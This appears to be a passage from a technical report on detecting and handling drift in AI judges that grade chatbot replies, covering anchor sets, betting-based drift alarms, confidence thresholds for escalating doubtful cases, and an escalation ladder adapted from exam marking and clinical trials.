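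Edits that seem to preserve a criterion's meaning are harder to notice. *When Rubrics Backfire*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, describes refinements that seemed to leave the criteria unchanged. Judges using them did as well as before on the usual validation benchmarks, but their accuracy on the work they were meant to grade fell by up to 27.9%. That is the worst case, so it doesn't show the effect of a typical edit.

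This can happen because a validation set tests only the kinds of work it contains. Suppose the refund shop tests a new wording on replies about clothing, then uses it on replies about furniture, where the refund period starts only after assembly. The clothing replies can't show whether the new wording makes the judge misread the assembly rule. Locking the criteria prevents unnoticed edits, but the shop still has to test each approved edit on every kind of reply the judge will grade.

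When the researchers used the affected judges to label training data for other models, those models learned the judges' bias. Restoring the rubric's old wording would not remove the bias from a model already trained on those labels.

An edited prompt can affect either the judge or the system it grades, with similar effects on the scores. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, from the same year's ICLR workshops, examined both. When the prompt implied the required output format instead of stating it, the number of outputs that broke the format rose from 8 to 34 out of 48, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10. The outputs had changed, so the lower score is not in itself judge drift.

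The researchers then took eight of the saved outputs and had the same judge model grade them with three versions of its prompt. The average scores were 0, 8 and 10. The judge marked all eight as breaking the format with the first prompt, and none with the other two.

Eight outputs are too few to show how often this happens, but the scores cover the entire scale. The scores also weaken the first result because, if the first judge prompt produced the count of 34, eight of those failures would disappear under either of the other prompts.

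Even careful rewording of a rubric can change which judges look harsh. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order of severity, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but for the English rubric the correlation was only 0.56. A team that chose a judge for being moderately strict might therefore find that it no longer is after they reword the rubric.

### Work unlike the validation set

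A judge can also become less accurate without changing. As noted earlier, the shop might switch to a chatbot whose mistakes are subtler. The refund judge would still give any particular reply the same verdict as before, but the error rates the shop measured with the old chatbot may no longer hold.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, measured how much accuracy is lost this way. They trained three open models as judges on pairs of answers, one of them correct, to olympiad-level maths problems. Some training pairs came from older, weaker systems, which solved about 25% of the problems, and others from newer, stronger ones, which solved about 45%. The researchers then separately varied which systems wrote the answers and whether the problems had appeared in the judge's training. All the test answers were new.

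The table gives results for judges trained on the older systems with the two main training methods combined. A verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders.

| Judge | Older systems, familiar problems | Older systems, new problems | Newer systems, familiar problems | Newer systems, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4% | 58.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
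| Ministral-8B | 61.4% | 56.7% | 56.4% | 53.3% |
| Mistral-24B | 76.9% | 71.4% | 71.9% | 65.2% |

The judges' accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points when they graded the older systems' answers to new problems. It fell another 3 to 6 points when the answers came from newer systems. A team that validated a judge on familiar problems and then used it on new problems and newer systems would overestimate its accuracy by 8 to 12 points.

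Unfamiliarity may not be the whole cause, because stronger systems could make mistakes that are harder to spot. Before any training as judges, the same models lost 3 to 5 points on new problems when the answers came from newer systems, so much of the trained judges' drop on those answers seems to reflect harder cases. But the untrained models lost less than 2 points when moving from problems familiar to the trained judges to new ones, so most of the trained judges' 5-point loss on new problems comes from their training.

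Training judges on the newer systems' answers is a cleaner test because it compares judges on the same cases. It raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, depending on the model and the training method. The retrained judges also did nearly as well on the older systems' answers, and sometimes better. But retraining changes the judge, so a team that retrains to fix apparent drift on a new chatbot's answers may introduce real drift.

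The judges in this study are small, old models, and they were judging maths problems, which have definite answers. A frontier model that judges from a prompt has no judge training of this kind to become outdated, so its reliability may change differently over time. It could still miss mistakes that were absent from the sample used to validate it.

### When the human standard moves

Suppose the judge passes the same 80 of 100 refund replies in January and June. In January, staff pass the same 80. By June, after several arguments with customers about postage, staff fail 10 of the 80 for making vague promises. Agreement falls from 100% to 90%, even though the judge's verdicts haven't changed.

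If the owner of the specification approved the stricter reading, the shop has a new version of its criteria. If nobody approved it, the staff have drifted, so the June labels are a poor standard for the judge and it would be a mistake to treat the 10 disagreements as the judge's errors.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured this kind of movement directly. They asked researchers to rate scientific ideas in more than one round and kept one idea the same. Its average rating rose slightly between rounds. The same person could also rate it quite differently each time, and test-retest reliability was only moderate. Some of that is random variation, not drift, but the small rise in the average suggests the raters became a little more lenient.

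By contrast, the relative importance raters gave to different qualities stayed largely stable, so in Zhang and Yang's terms, the origin moved more than the order. The study also found that optimising for one round of ratings brought no lasting improvement in later ones. A judge fitted to a single set of human labels may likewise learn preferences that people held only temporarily.

### How far AI judges resemble human examiners

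Psychometrics, the study of measurement in education and psychology, has long treated drift as a standard fault in human examiners, alongside differences in severity. Sunkavalli borrowed its methods, including a model that separates the quality of an essay from the harshness of whoever marks it. Leaving out a term for repeated runs, the model is

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − α − δ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that an essay receives score k, θ is the essay's quality, α is the examiner's severity, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching score k from the score below. If an examiner becomes harsher, α rises while θ stays the same.

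The model works equally well for people and AI judges as long as one number can describe a judge's severity. That condition fails for Gemma's update, because the new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones.

AI judges also differ from each other far more than trained examiners seem to. On four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained people, the pair's average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale. The gap between the highest and lowest averages of 11 AI judges was 15% to 33%, depending on the set. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair exaggerates the contrast, but on a fairer measure of spread the AI judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much. The human scores come from one occasion, so they show how much trained examiners differ in severity, not how much they drift. Still, the update from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 shifted scores on the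 Brazilian essays by 13% of the scale, more than ten times the largest gap between the paired examiners on the English essays.

An AI judge's severity tends to change suddenly, when someone replaces or edits part of the judge. An AI model with fixed files and settings doesn't tire, so it lacks the gradual change that fatigue or experience may cause in a human examiner.

A jump also affects more verdicts when a single AI judge does all the marking. If that judge becomes 100 points harsher, the overall average falls by 100 points, compared with 5 points if one of 20 examiners who share the marking equally becomes that much harsher.

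However, AI judges are easier to study than human examiners. An AI judge can mark the same essay twice with no record of the first mark, which a human examiner may remember. A team that has kept the model's files, prompt and settings can also run January's judge on June's replies.

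## How can drift be detected and told apart from a change in the judged system?

Suppose the refund judge passed 80% of the chatbot's replies in January and passes 72% in June. The chatbot may be writing worse replies, or the judge may have become harsher. The two causes need different fixes, and the pass rate alone can't distinguish them. A steady pass rate doesn't rule out either change, because a worse chatbot and a more lenient judge can cancel each other out.

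*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges at Netflix that check short texts explaining why the service recommends a title. The paper treats a sustained fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the model writing the drafts has got worse. A harsher judge would cause the same fall, so the conclusion is safe only if other evidence shows that the judge hasn't changed. Netflix has people label a sample every week, which helps to provide that evidence.

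### Scoring the same replies again

The shop can tell judge drift from a change in the chatbot by having the judge grade old replies again. It builds an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with frozen human labels. This might be 200 replies from January, each saved with the customer's message, the order record and the policy in force that day. A change in the chatbot can't affect these replies, so if the judge's scores on them move by more than its usual retest noise, the judge has changed.

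If an agent judge looks up orders in the live database, a change in the data can alter its verdict on an anchor, so the shop also has to give the judge a saved copy of the database.

Examiners have long worked this way. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, a report from the testing organisation ETS, describe trend scoring, in which a question is reused in a second exam and the new markers regrade some papers from the first. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a related practice, in which exam organisers mix answers already scored by experts into those being marked. Mixing anchors into live replies also suits AI judges, because both then go through the same prompt, settings and software. Anchors sent to the model by a separate script would not reveal a fault such as the shortened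 database result in Im's study.

The choice of anchors can create the appearance of drift. Donoghue and Sgammato give an example in which 100 papers are each scored 1 or 2 and then scored again, with both scores equally likely the second time whatever the first score was. If half the papers first scored 1 and half scored 2, the average stays at 1.5. If 90 first scored 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the markers look stricter. If 80 first scored 1, it rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and they look more lenient. The markers score the same way the second time in all three cases. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, found that the rate of exact agreement can mislead in the same way.

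The shop would make this mistake if it chose 200 replies that the judge had graded correctly in January. If the judge graded them again, a few verdicts would flip by chance, and every flip would be an error, so agreement would fall from 100% without any drift. To avoid this, the shop can choose the anchors first, have the judge grade them again, and use those scores as the baseline. Donoghue and Sgammato group the papers by original score and, within each group, compare the later scores with a second marking from the original occasion. In their simulations, this detected drift well with few false alarms.

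### Betting against an unchanged judge

Li's June 2026 preprint turns anchor scores into a continuous test. The judge re-scores a randomly drawn anchor at regular intervals between live items. The method subtracts the human label from the judge's score. Both run from 0 to 1, so the gap runs from −1 to 1, and it is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

Before monitoring starts, the judge scores the whole anchor set, and the average of g becomes the baseline, g₀. A judge that was always a little lenient has a baseline above 0.5, and only a departure from that baseline counts as drift.

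The evidence for drift starts at 1, and each anchor multiplies it by a factor. In the test for greater leniency, the factor is

1 + λ(g − g₀)

and in the test for greater harshness it is 1 + λ(g₀ − g). The number λ is called the bet. It works like the stake of a gambler who suspects that the judge has become more lenient. The stake grows when the gap is above the baseline and shrinks when it is below. The method sets each bet using only earlier anchors, and a cap on the bet stops the evidence from going below zero.

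With R criteria there are 2R running totals, one for each direction on each criterion. The alarm sounds when any of them reaches 2R/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm.

Suppose there is one criterion and α is 5%, so the threshold is 2 / 0.05 = 40. The judge becomes more lenient by 0.10 on its original scale, which raises the rescaled gap by 0.05. With a bet of 1 and no noise, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.05. The evidence first exceeds 40 at the 76th anchor, which sets off the alarm. If every tenth item is an anchor, the alarm comes after about 760 items.

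Noise delays the alarm. If the gaps alternate between 0.25 above the baseline and 0.15 below it, they still average 0.05 above it, but each pair of anchors multiplies the evidence by 1.25 × 0.85 = 1.0625 instead of 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025. The alarm then takes about 120 anchors. The method also needs some anchors to find a suitable bet.

The shop may check the evidence after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%. If the judge hasn't changed, a randomly drawn anchor is on average at the baseline, so the expected factor is 1 whatever the bet. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) sets out the relevant result, Ville's inequality. Evidence that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1/40 chance of ever reaching 40. Similarly, if gamblers each bring £1 to a fair game and leave if they reach £40, on average they can't finish with more than £1 each, so at most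 one in 40 can reach £40. The test has two running totals, so the chance that either ever reaches 40, however often the shop checks, is at most 2/40, or 5%.

The alarm could work without the human labels, because they never change and a new judge's scores would shift anyway. But subtracting the labels from the scores removes some of the variation between good and bad anchors, which makes a shift easier to see. The labels also show whether the judge has moved towards or away from the human standard, since an improvement sets off the alarm too.

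### Blaming the judge or the product

A second betting process monitors live work for a fall in quality. In Li's set-up, a cheap judge scores every item and a stronger judge scores about 30% of them. The anchors test the stronger judge. If it becomes harsher, its scores on live work fall as well, so both alarms may sound. The method then returns one of three verdicts:

- "none", if neither alarm has sounded;
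- "judge", if the anchor alarm sounds before the product alarm, or within a set number of items after it, called the guard window;
- "system", if the product alarm sounds and the guard window passes without an anchor alarm.

The guard window is necessary because the product alarm can sound first even when a change in the judge caused it. A longer window delays a "system" verdict but does not change the limit on false "judge" verdicts. If both the judge and the product have changed, the intended verdict is "judge", because a changed judge makes the product alarm unreliable. The shop then has to deal with the judge before it can tell whether the chatbot has changed.

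Li tested the method on two datasets with human scores: HelpSteer2, which contains chat assistants' answers, and TL;DR, which contains summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, and any change was made at item 300. In runs where the judge changed, it was given the stricter prompt described earlier. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors for every five items. Each row of the table shows the verdicts from 60 runs on each dataset, with a guard window of 300 items.

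| What changed | HelpSteer2: none / system / judge | TL;DR: none / system / judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 / 0 / 2 | 58 / 0 / 2 |
| The product | 17 / 41 / 2 | 2 / 56 / 2 |
| The judge | 0 / 3 / 57 | 0 / 0 / 60 |
| Both | 0 / 7 / 53 | 0 / 0 / 60 |

On HelpSteer2, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of the 120 runs where the judge had changed. With a window of 50 items, it would have done so in 91. Results were better on TL;DR because the stricter prompt lowered scores more there. The method was worse at detecting declines in the product, missing 17 of 60 on HelpSteer2.

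Li also replaced the stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Li presents this as a silent version change, although Flash is also a smaller model. The method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR. The HelpSteer2 count seems to include two runs in which the alarm sounded before the change, because a separate comparison that excludes early alarms gives a detection rate of 97%. The median delay on HelpSteer2 was 498 items, which would be about a day and a half for a shop that sends 10,000 replies a month.

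The method did not attribute the change to the product in any of these runs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new judge was more lenient and the product alarm responds only to falling scores. The stricter prompt is the fairer test because it lowers scores, which can trigger the product alarm falsely.

The number of anchors also matters. In another test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores, used only 50 anchors, re-scored one for every 20 items, and set the guard window to 50. Although only the judge had changed, the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. Using too few anchors can therefore be worse than using none, because the shop may be confident in a wrong diagnosis. The shop also has to re-score anchors more often if it monitors the chatbot more closely. Li's main set-up cost about 64% as much as having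 the stronger judge score every item, and a version costing 21% missed most declines in the product.

The evidence so far comes from one single-author preprint that used two datasets and only Gemini judges. The 60 runs are simulations that draw on the same stored scores, so they test a few changes many times.

Using stored scores also made the task easier, because an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score, although a real judge's scores often vary. If the shop takes its baseline from one noisy round of scoring, the baseline will be slightly off, and that error can build up over thousands of anchors until it sets off a false alarm. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce that risk.

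### False alarms from repeated testing

A more familiar approach uses a z-test at the 5% level to compare the average gap on recent anchors with the baseline, and repeats the test after every anchor. Li found that this raised a false alarm on 75% of drift-free streams from HelpSteer2 and 67% of those from TL;DR.

The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests on overlapping data aren't independent, so the risk grows more slowly, but it still grows as long as the shop keeps testing. A dashboard that turns red whenever the latest weekly figure is "significant" has the same problem.

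Li also tried an older method, the Page–Hinkley test, after calibrating it on drift-free streams. It gave false alarms on 8% and 3% of streams but detected the switch to Flash in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR. *What Changed?* (2026), a study of drift detection across machine learning, also warns against repeated testing. Its betting process raised no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect real drift.

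The betting guarantee covers one stretch of monitoring. After an alarm, the shop sets a new baseline and starts again, with another 5% risk of a false alarm. Over ten such stretches, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 40%. To keep the total below 5%, the shop can allow a 2.5% risk for the first stretch, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving it for each stretch after that. With one criterion, the thresholds would be 80, 160 and so on, so later changes would take longer to detect.

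The guarantee also requires that the order of the scores carry no information, an assumption that real data can break. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) used a betting alarm to decide when to adjust forecasts of quantities such as traffic and electricity use. The alarm sounded in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data that met the assumption, but in 135 of 135 runs on real data with no added faults. The real data may have contained some drift, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the alarm also sounded in 60 of 60 runs of the full system on artificial data without drift.

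These were forecasting systems, and anchors should be less prone to false alarms because the shop draws them at random from a fixed set. False alarms are more likely with live replies. After Christmas, for example, many customers ask about returns at once, so hard cases tend to cluster, and the product alarm may sound for that reason alone. Han and Qu recommend running any such alarm on drift-free data before relying on it. The shop could do this by having a saved copy of its judge grade the anchors many times and counting the alarms.

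### Drift that an average hides

Suppose the refund judge becomes more lenient only about forbidden promises. The rescaled gap rises by 0.15 on that criterion and stays the same on the other two, so the average rises by 0.05. With a bet of 1 and no noise, a shop that monitors only the average gets its alarm at the 76th anchor, as before. If it monitors each criterion separately, the threshold rises to 2 × 3 / 0.05 = 120, but each anchor multiplies the evidence on forbidden promises by 1.15, so the alarm comes at the 35th. Separate monitoring is slower when the drift is even. If all three gaps rise by 0.05, the alarm comes at the 99th anchor instead of the 76th.

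The same problem arises with topics. If a tenth of the replies concern furniture and the gap rises by 0.30 on those alone, the overall gap rises by only 0.03. Li's method separates criteria but pools all topics, so it would be slow to detect such a change. Dividing the anchors by topic makes the change easier to detect, but each topic then needs enough anchors.

Drift can also depend on the quality of the work. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma's new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and 0.43 on the strongest, so the shifts largely cancelled out in the average. In Li's switch to Flash, no criterion's average score moved by more than 0.072, yet the two judges scored 16% to 37% of items differently, depending on the criterion. Some of those differences may be retest noise, which Li didn't measure.

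A shop therefore needs several indicators.

| Indicator | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor gap per criterion | A judge that has become harsher or more lenient on that criterion | Opposite shifts that cancel out; kinds of reply absent from the anchors |
| Score distribution | Scores bunching on one value; a sudden change in the pass rate | On live replies, whether the judge or the chatbot caused it |
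| Share of selections changed | Changes in ranking, or in which anchors pass, that leave the average alone | Which selection is better |
| Retest disagreement | A judge that has become erratic | Errors the judge repeats every time |
| Deferral rate | More cases that the judge can't decide, or a change in its readiness to decide | Wrong verdicts on cases it does decide |
| Human overturn rate | Errors on live replies, including new kinds | Verdicts that nobody reviews; a change in the reviewers' own standard |

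The share of selections changed means little without retest disagreement beside it, because some selections change on any repeat.

The human overturn rate depends on which verdicts people see. If staff review only the drafts that the judge failed, they will overturn some wrong fails but never see a wrong pass. If the judge started passing everything, they would have nothing to review, and the overturn rate would no longer show any errors. The shop should also send the same reviewers a random sample of passes.

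Zhang and Yang use some of these indicators, in a fixed order, to diagnose a new judge version before it goes into use. They first check whether more than half the scores fall on one value, or whether the judge has stopped separating sound work from flawed work. Next they check whether the ranking has changed by more than it does between two runs of the same version. Last, they check whether the judge has become harsher or more lenient overall. This takes about 200 calls on a varied set of anchors. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their results, but applied them unchanged to two pairs of commercial models. In both pairs, they diagnosed a shift in severity without a loss of discrimination. They checked one pair, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, on a larger sample, which confirmed the diagnosis.

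### Cases the anchors don't cover

An anchor set shows only how the judge treats the kinds of reply it contains. If the shop starts selling furniture in March, anchors from January contain no furniture replies, so the judge can score them all as before while misreading the new assembly rule. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) counts this loss of agreement as judge drift too, although the judge hasn't changed.

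Detecting drift requires fresh human labels. Kleinkop and colleagues track the average error on the most recent labelled cases and act when it passes a threshold. Their experiments assume an immediate human label for every case, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Most teams would have labels for only a small sample of cases, and some of those labels would arrive late.

Netflix's weekly check is closer to what a company could manage. Kong and colleagues draw about 300 explanations a week, with extra weight on newer titles, and have at least three people label each one. The majority label counts as correct. They then measure how well the judge and each person match it, and raise an alert if

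judge's score < average human score − 2 × standard deviation of the human scores

They apply this rule to the share of bad explanations the judge fails, the share of good ones it passes, and whether its reasons for failing an explanation match the people's reasons. They also apply it separately to new titles, where problems are likely to appear first.

The limit is lower for harder samples, because people disagree more on hard cases. But careless labelling also lowers it. If three people catch 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad explanations, the average is 90% and the standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge has to catch 80%. If they catch 100%, 85% and 70%, the judge has to catch only 55%. A company that uses this rule should also set a fixed minimum.

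Netflix's judge stayed within the limits in every weekly sample during a five-week test, so the alert has never been tested on real drift in operation. The reviewers did find faults that the measures had missed. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural settings, and others met every required criterion but still read oddly. Measures of agreement on the existing criteria could not have exposed these faults, because the rubric didn't cover them.

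Anchors and fresh labels help narrow down the cause of a fall in the pass rate. If the judge's scores on the anchors have changed, the judge has changed. If they haven't, and the judge still agrees with staff on fresh replies, the chatbot has probably got worse. If the anchor scores are steady but agreement on fresh replies has fallen, either the judge is misgrading new kinds of reply or the staff's standard has changed. Staff can check which by relabelling some old anchors without seeing the original labels. If the new labels differ from the old ones by more than the staff's usual disagreement, the standard has changed.

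### Keeping an anchor set usable

Anchors become outdated over time. Saving the policy with each anchor keeps its label correct when the refund period changes. But if the owner decides that vague promises now count as forbidden, the old labels no longer match the shop's standard. The alarm can still detect a change in the judge, but the gap no longer shows whether the judge improved.

Anchors can also leak. If they and their labels end up in the training data of the judge's next model, that model may score the anchors perfectly but other replies no better than before. An engineer who keeps adjusting the prompt until the judge scores the anchors correctly causes the same problem without any training. Sunkavalli checked for leaked essays by giving each model the first 150 words and measuring how closely its continuation matched the real text, with newly invented essays for comparison. This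 check can miss leaks, because a model could fail to recite an essay and still have learned its score. The shop should keep its anchors private and use a separate set of replies for adjusting the prompt.

Even fresh, private anchors may give a wrong estimate of a shift's size. Zhang and Yang built half of their 48 anchors from clearly sound or clearly flawed proposals. The new Gemma looked stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the wider pool. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the anchors showed a smaller shift than the pool, 0.45 compared with 0.73. Anchors chosen to cover difficult cases are good for detecting a change, but the shop needs a random sample of live replies to estimate how many verdicts the change affects.

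When the shop replaces old anchors, it should have the same judge score both sets at the same time and record a separate baseline for each. If it changes the anchors and the judge together, it cannot tell whether a new average gap comes from the judge or from the new replies.

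## What should happen when a judge fails?

A judge can fail on one reply or in general, and the two failures need different responses. Suppose a draft tells a customer "we'll make sure you're not out of pocket", and the refund judge can't tell whether that promises to refund the postage. The shop can send this reply to a member of staff and let the judge continue with the rest. This is case escalation, in which a stronger judge or a human decides a single doubtful case. But if the judge has started to approve most forbidden promises with full confidence, few will look doubtful, so few will reach the staff. The shop then needs judge escalation, acting on the judge itself, for example by suspending it.

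### Passing on doubtful cases

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose which verdicts to trust so that the trusted verdicts agree with people at a rate fixed in advance. Its judges pick the better of two answers. The judge models are old by now, but the procedure doesn't depend on them.

Jung and colleagues' method begins by estimating the judge's confidence. They prompt the judge five times, each time with example choices from a different human annotator, and average the results. Confidence is high only when these simulated annotators agree. Asking the judge how sure it is works badly. On one set of chat answers, GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence differed from its actual agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Simulating annotators cut that gap to under 10 points.

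The procedure then uses about 500 cases that people have labelled to set the threshold, λ, above which the judge's verdict stands. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step it counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the cases above the threshold, then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, to allow for the chance that the sample understates it.

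Suppose the shop tolerates 10% disagreement. At one threshold, the judge decides 300 cases and gets 20 wrong. That is a rate of 6.7%, with an upper confidence limit of about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. At the next threshold, the judge decides 320 cases and gets 28 wrong. The observed rate of 8.8% is still below 10%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the procedure keeps the earlier threshold.

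Cases below the threshold go to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and then to a stronger one still. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a shop would pass the case to a person. The guarantee is

P(verdict matches people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the disagreement the shop tolerates. An unrepresentative set of labelled cases can still produce a bad threshold, but the chance of that is at most δ, which was 10% in the experiments. The table shows results over 1,000 random splits of the data.

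| Method | Summaries decided | Runs reaching 90% agreement | Chat answers decided | Runs reaching 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges in turn, threshold from the upper limit | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A threshold based on the observed rate missed the target about half the time. Using the upper limit instead fixed this without leaving many more cases undecided. But the judges still left around 40% of cases undecided, so staff at a shop sending 10,000 replies a month would have to read about 4,000 of them. Those cases were also harder for human annotators, who agreed with the majority 82% of the time, compared with 90% on the cases the judges decided. One employee's opinion may therefore not settle an escalated case.

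### Why drift breaks the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones and that the judge hasn't changed. Jung and colleagues tested one way of breaking the first assumption, by setting the threshold on answers from some chat models and using it on answers from others. They still met the target in over 90% of runs, but they didn't test a change in the judge.

Suppose that in January 600 of every 1,000 refund replies clear the threshold, and 30 of those verdicts (5%) are wrong. The other 400 go to staff. Then the provider updates the model, and the new version is more confident about everything. Now 900 replies clear the threshold, 108 of those verdicts (12%) are wrong, and staff see only 100 replies. A manager could easily mistake the shorter queue for progress. The shop therefore has to set the threshold again after any change to the judge, and it needs the anchors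 to detect unannounced changes.

Even if the judge hasn't changed, the guarantee covers only its average error rate across trusted verdicts. If only 2% of those verdicts concern postage, the judge can get every one of them wrong and still meet a 10% limit. A separate threshold for each criterion would prevent this, but each threshold needs its own labelled cases.

### Scoring the risk of a single verdict

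Some teams use a panel of judges and treat a split vote as the sign of a doubtful case. That misses the errors that most of the panel share. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, published in October, propose a risk score for each panel verdict that needs no human labels. It combines three warning signs:

- U, how evenly the panel's preference is split between the two answers;
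- C, how uncertain each judge is and how far its probability departs from what the other judges' responses predict;
- S, how much the probabilities move when someone swaps the order of the answers or rewords the rubric.

Each is expressed as a percentile, z, among a reference set of cases, and the score is

risk = 1 − [(1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)]^(1/3)

In one test case, the three values were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a risk of 0.794. In another, every judge on the panel chose the wrong answer. The vote looked perfect, but the judges' preferences were extremely sensitive to the changed conditions, so the risk was 0.967.

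Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 27% of the time on average. In the half with the lowest risk scores, 14.7% were wrong, compared with 17.4% when the best of the simpler measures chose the half. The gain is modest, and on one set of chat comparisons almost a fifth of the lowest-risk half were still wrong. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when the judges share a bias. The score is useful for deciding which replies staff should read first, but it can't replace a random sample with human labels.

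### How exam boards act on a marker

When an examiner marks inaccurately, exam boards in England can retrain the examiner as well as correct the marks. *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), guidance from the exams regulator Ofqual, describes the procedure. Before on-screen marking starts, senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree a mark for each. Most boards mix these "seeds" at random into the real work, and examiners can't tell which they are. If an examiner's mark on a seed is far off, the board may stop the examiner, retrain them, and check their marking again before letting them continue. It may also check and correct the marking they have already done. *Marking and moderation*, an earlier Ofqual guide, adds that the senior examiners agree in advance how far off a mark can be, and that a board can stop a marker permanently.

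At the Welsh exam board WJEC, the subject officer and the principal examiner review the feedback on each examiner, then let the earlier marks stand, adjust them across all or part of the range, or have a senior examiner mark the scripts again. Adjustment wouldn't help with the refund judge's pass/fail verdicts, because it can correct a pass rate but not individual verdicts.

Seeds do the same job as anchors, but an exam board loses very little capacity when it stops one examiner, because the marking is spread across many contracts. In summer 2025, students in England produced over 17 million scripts and examiners fulfilled about 73,000 marking contracts, or roughly 230 scripts per contract (Ofqual, 2025). A shop that stops its only judge loses all its capacity, so it has to arrange a replacement beforehand.

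### How a clinical trial corrects its raters

Trials of antidepressants depend on clinicians who interview patients and score how depressed they are. *Quality Assurance of Depression Ratings in Psychiatric Clinical Trials* (Sapko, Kolesar and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which a second person listened to a recording of every interview within 24 to 48 hours and scored it without knowing the first score. On a scale from 0 to 60, a gap of 4 points or more led to a discussion with the rater and, if necessary, retraining. Reviewers could also step in because of how a rater conducted an interview, for instance if it was unusually short or full of leading questions. An equivalent fault in an agent judge would be issuing a pass without running the required database query.

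The two scores were within 3 points in 223 of 236 cases (94.5%). The share rose from 88% at the first visit analysed to 100% at the last. Sapko and colleagues think retraining was the likely reason, but the trial had no comparison group without retraining, and they work for the company that sponsored it. The 3-point limit flagged 13 pairs as discrepant, while the looser 6-point limit common in the industry would have flagged only 6. A team that chooses its limit after seeing the results can therefore change how many failures it reports.

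### A ladder for AI judges

The proposed ladder below adapts these practices to the refund judge. Its last column shows which parts have a precedent and which are new suggestions. The precedents come from human markers, so the ladder as a whole is untested on AI judges.

| Step | Trigger | Action | Who is responsible | Time limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm | An anchor alarm, or an unusual number of overturned verdicts | Score more anchors; have people label 200 recent replies blind | The checker | Two days | Clinical trials for blind review within 48 hours; the rest is a suggestion |
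| 2. Stop the judge from deciding alone | A confirmed fault, or no answer from step 1 in time | Staff approve each reply before it goes out | The checker orders it; the owner carries it out | One hour | Exam marking for the pause; the division of roles and the limit are suggestions |
| 3. Switch to a fallback | Staff cannot keep up | Use a saved earlier judge, program checks or a second judge that has already passed its tests | The owner | One day | Exam boards give scripts to another examiner; testing the fallback first is a suggestion |
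| 4. Re-examine past verdicts | A confirmed fault | Review verdicts back to the last clean check; tell those who relied on them | The owner, with reviewers who have no stake | Two days for the warning, ten for the review | Exam marking for the review; the warning and limits are suggestions |
| 5. Repair and revalidate, or retire | A known cause, or none found in time | Test the repaired judge on unseen cases before it returns | Engineers repair; the checker approves | 30 days, then retire | Exam marking for retraining, rechecking and permanent removal; the limit is a suggestion |

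Official guidance sets no minimum accuracy for judges, so the shop has to write its own limits into the judge specification before anything goes wrong.

### Confirming before acting

Confirming an alarm before suspending the judge guards against false alarms. Suppose the judge changes in 10 of 100 monitoring periods and the anchor alarm catches 9 of those changes. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the other 90 periods produce 4 or 5 more alarms, so about a third of all alarms are false. If every alarm led straight to a suspension, staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. *Who Drifted* points out that mistaking the cause can do harm in both directions. A team may undo a good update to its product, or release a worse product because it dismissed the alarm as a problem with the judge.

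The shop can also increase its checking gradually before an alarm sounds. For monitoring the product, *Who Drifted* varies the chance that an item goes to the stronger judge:

π = π₀ + (1 − π₀) × (evidence so far / alarm threshold)

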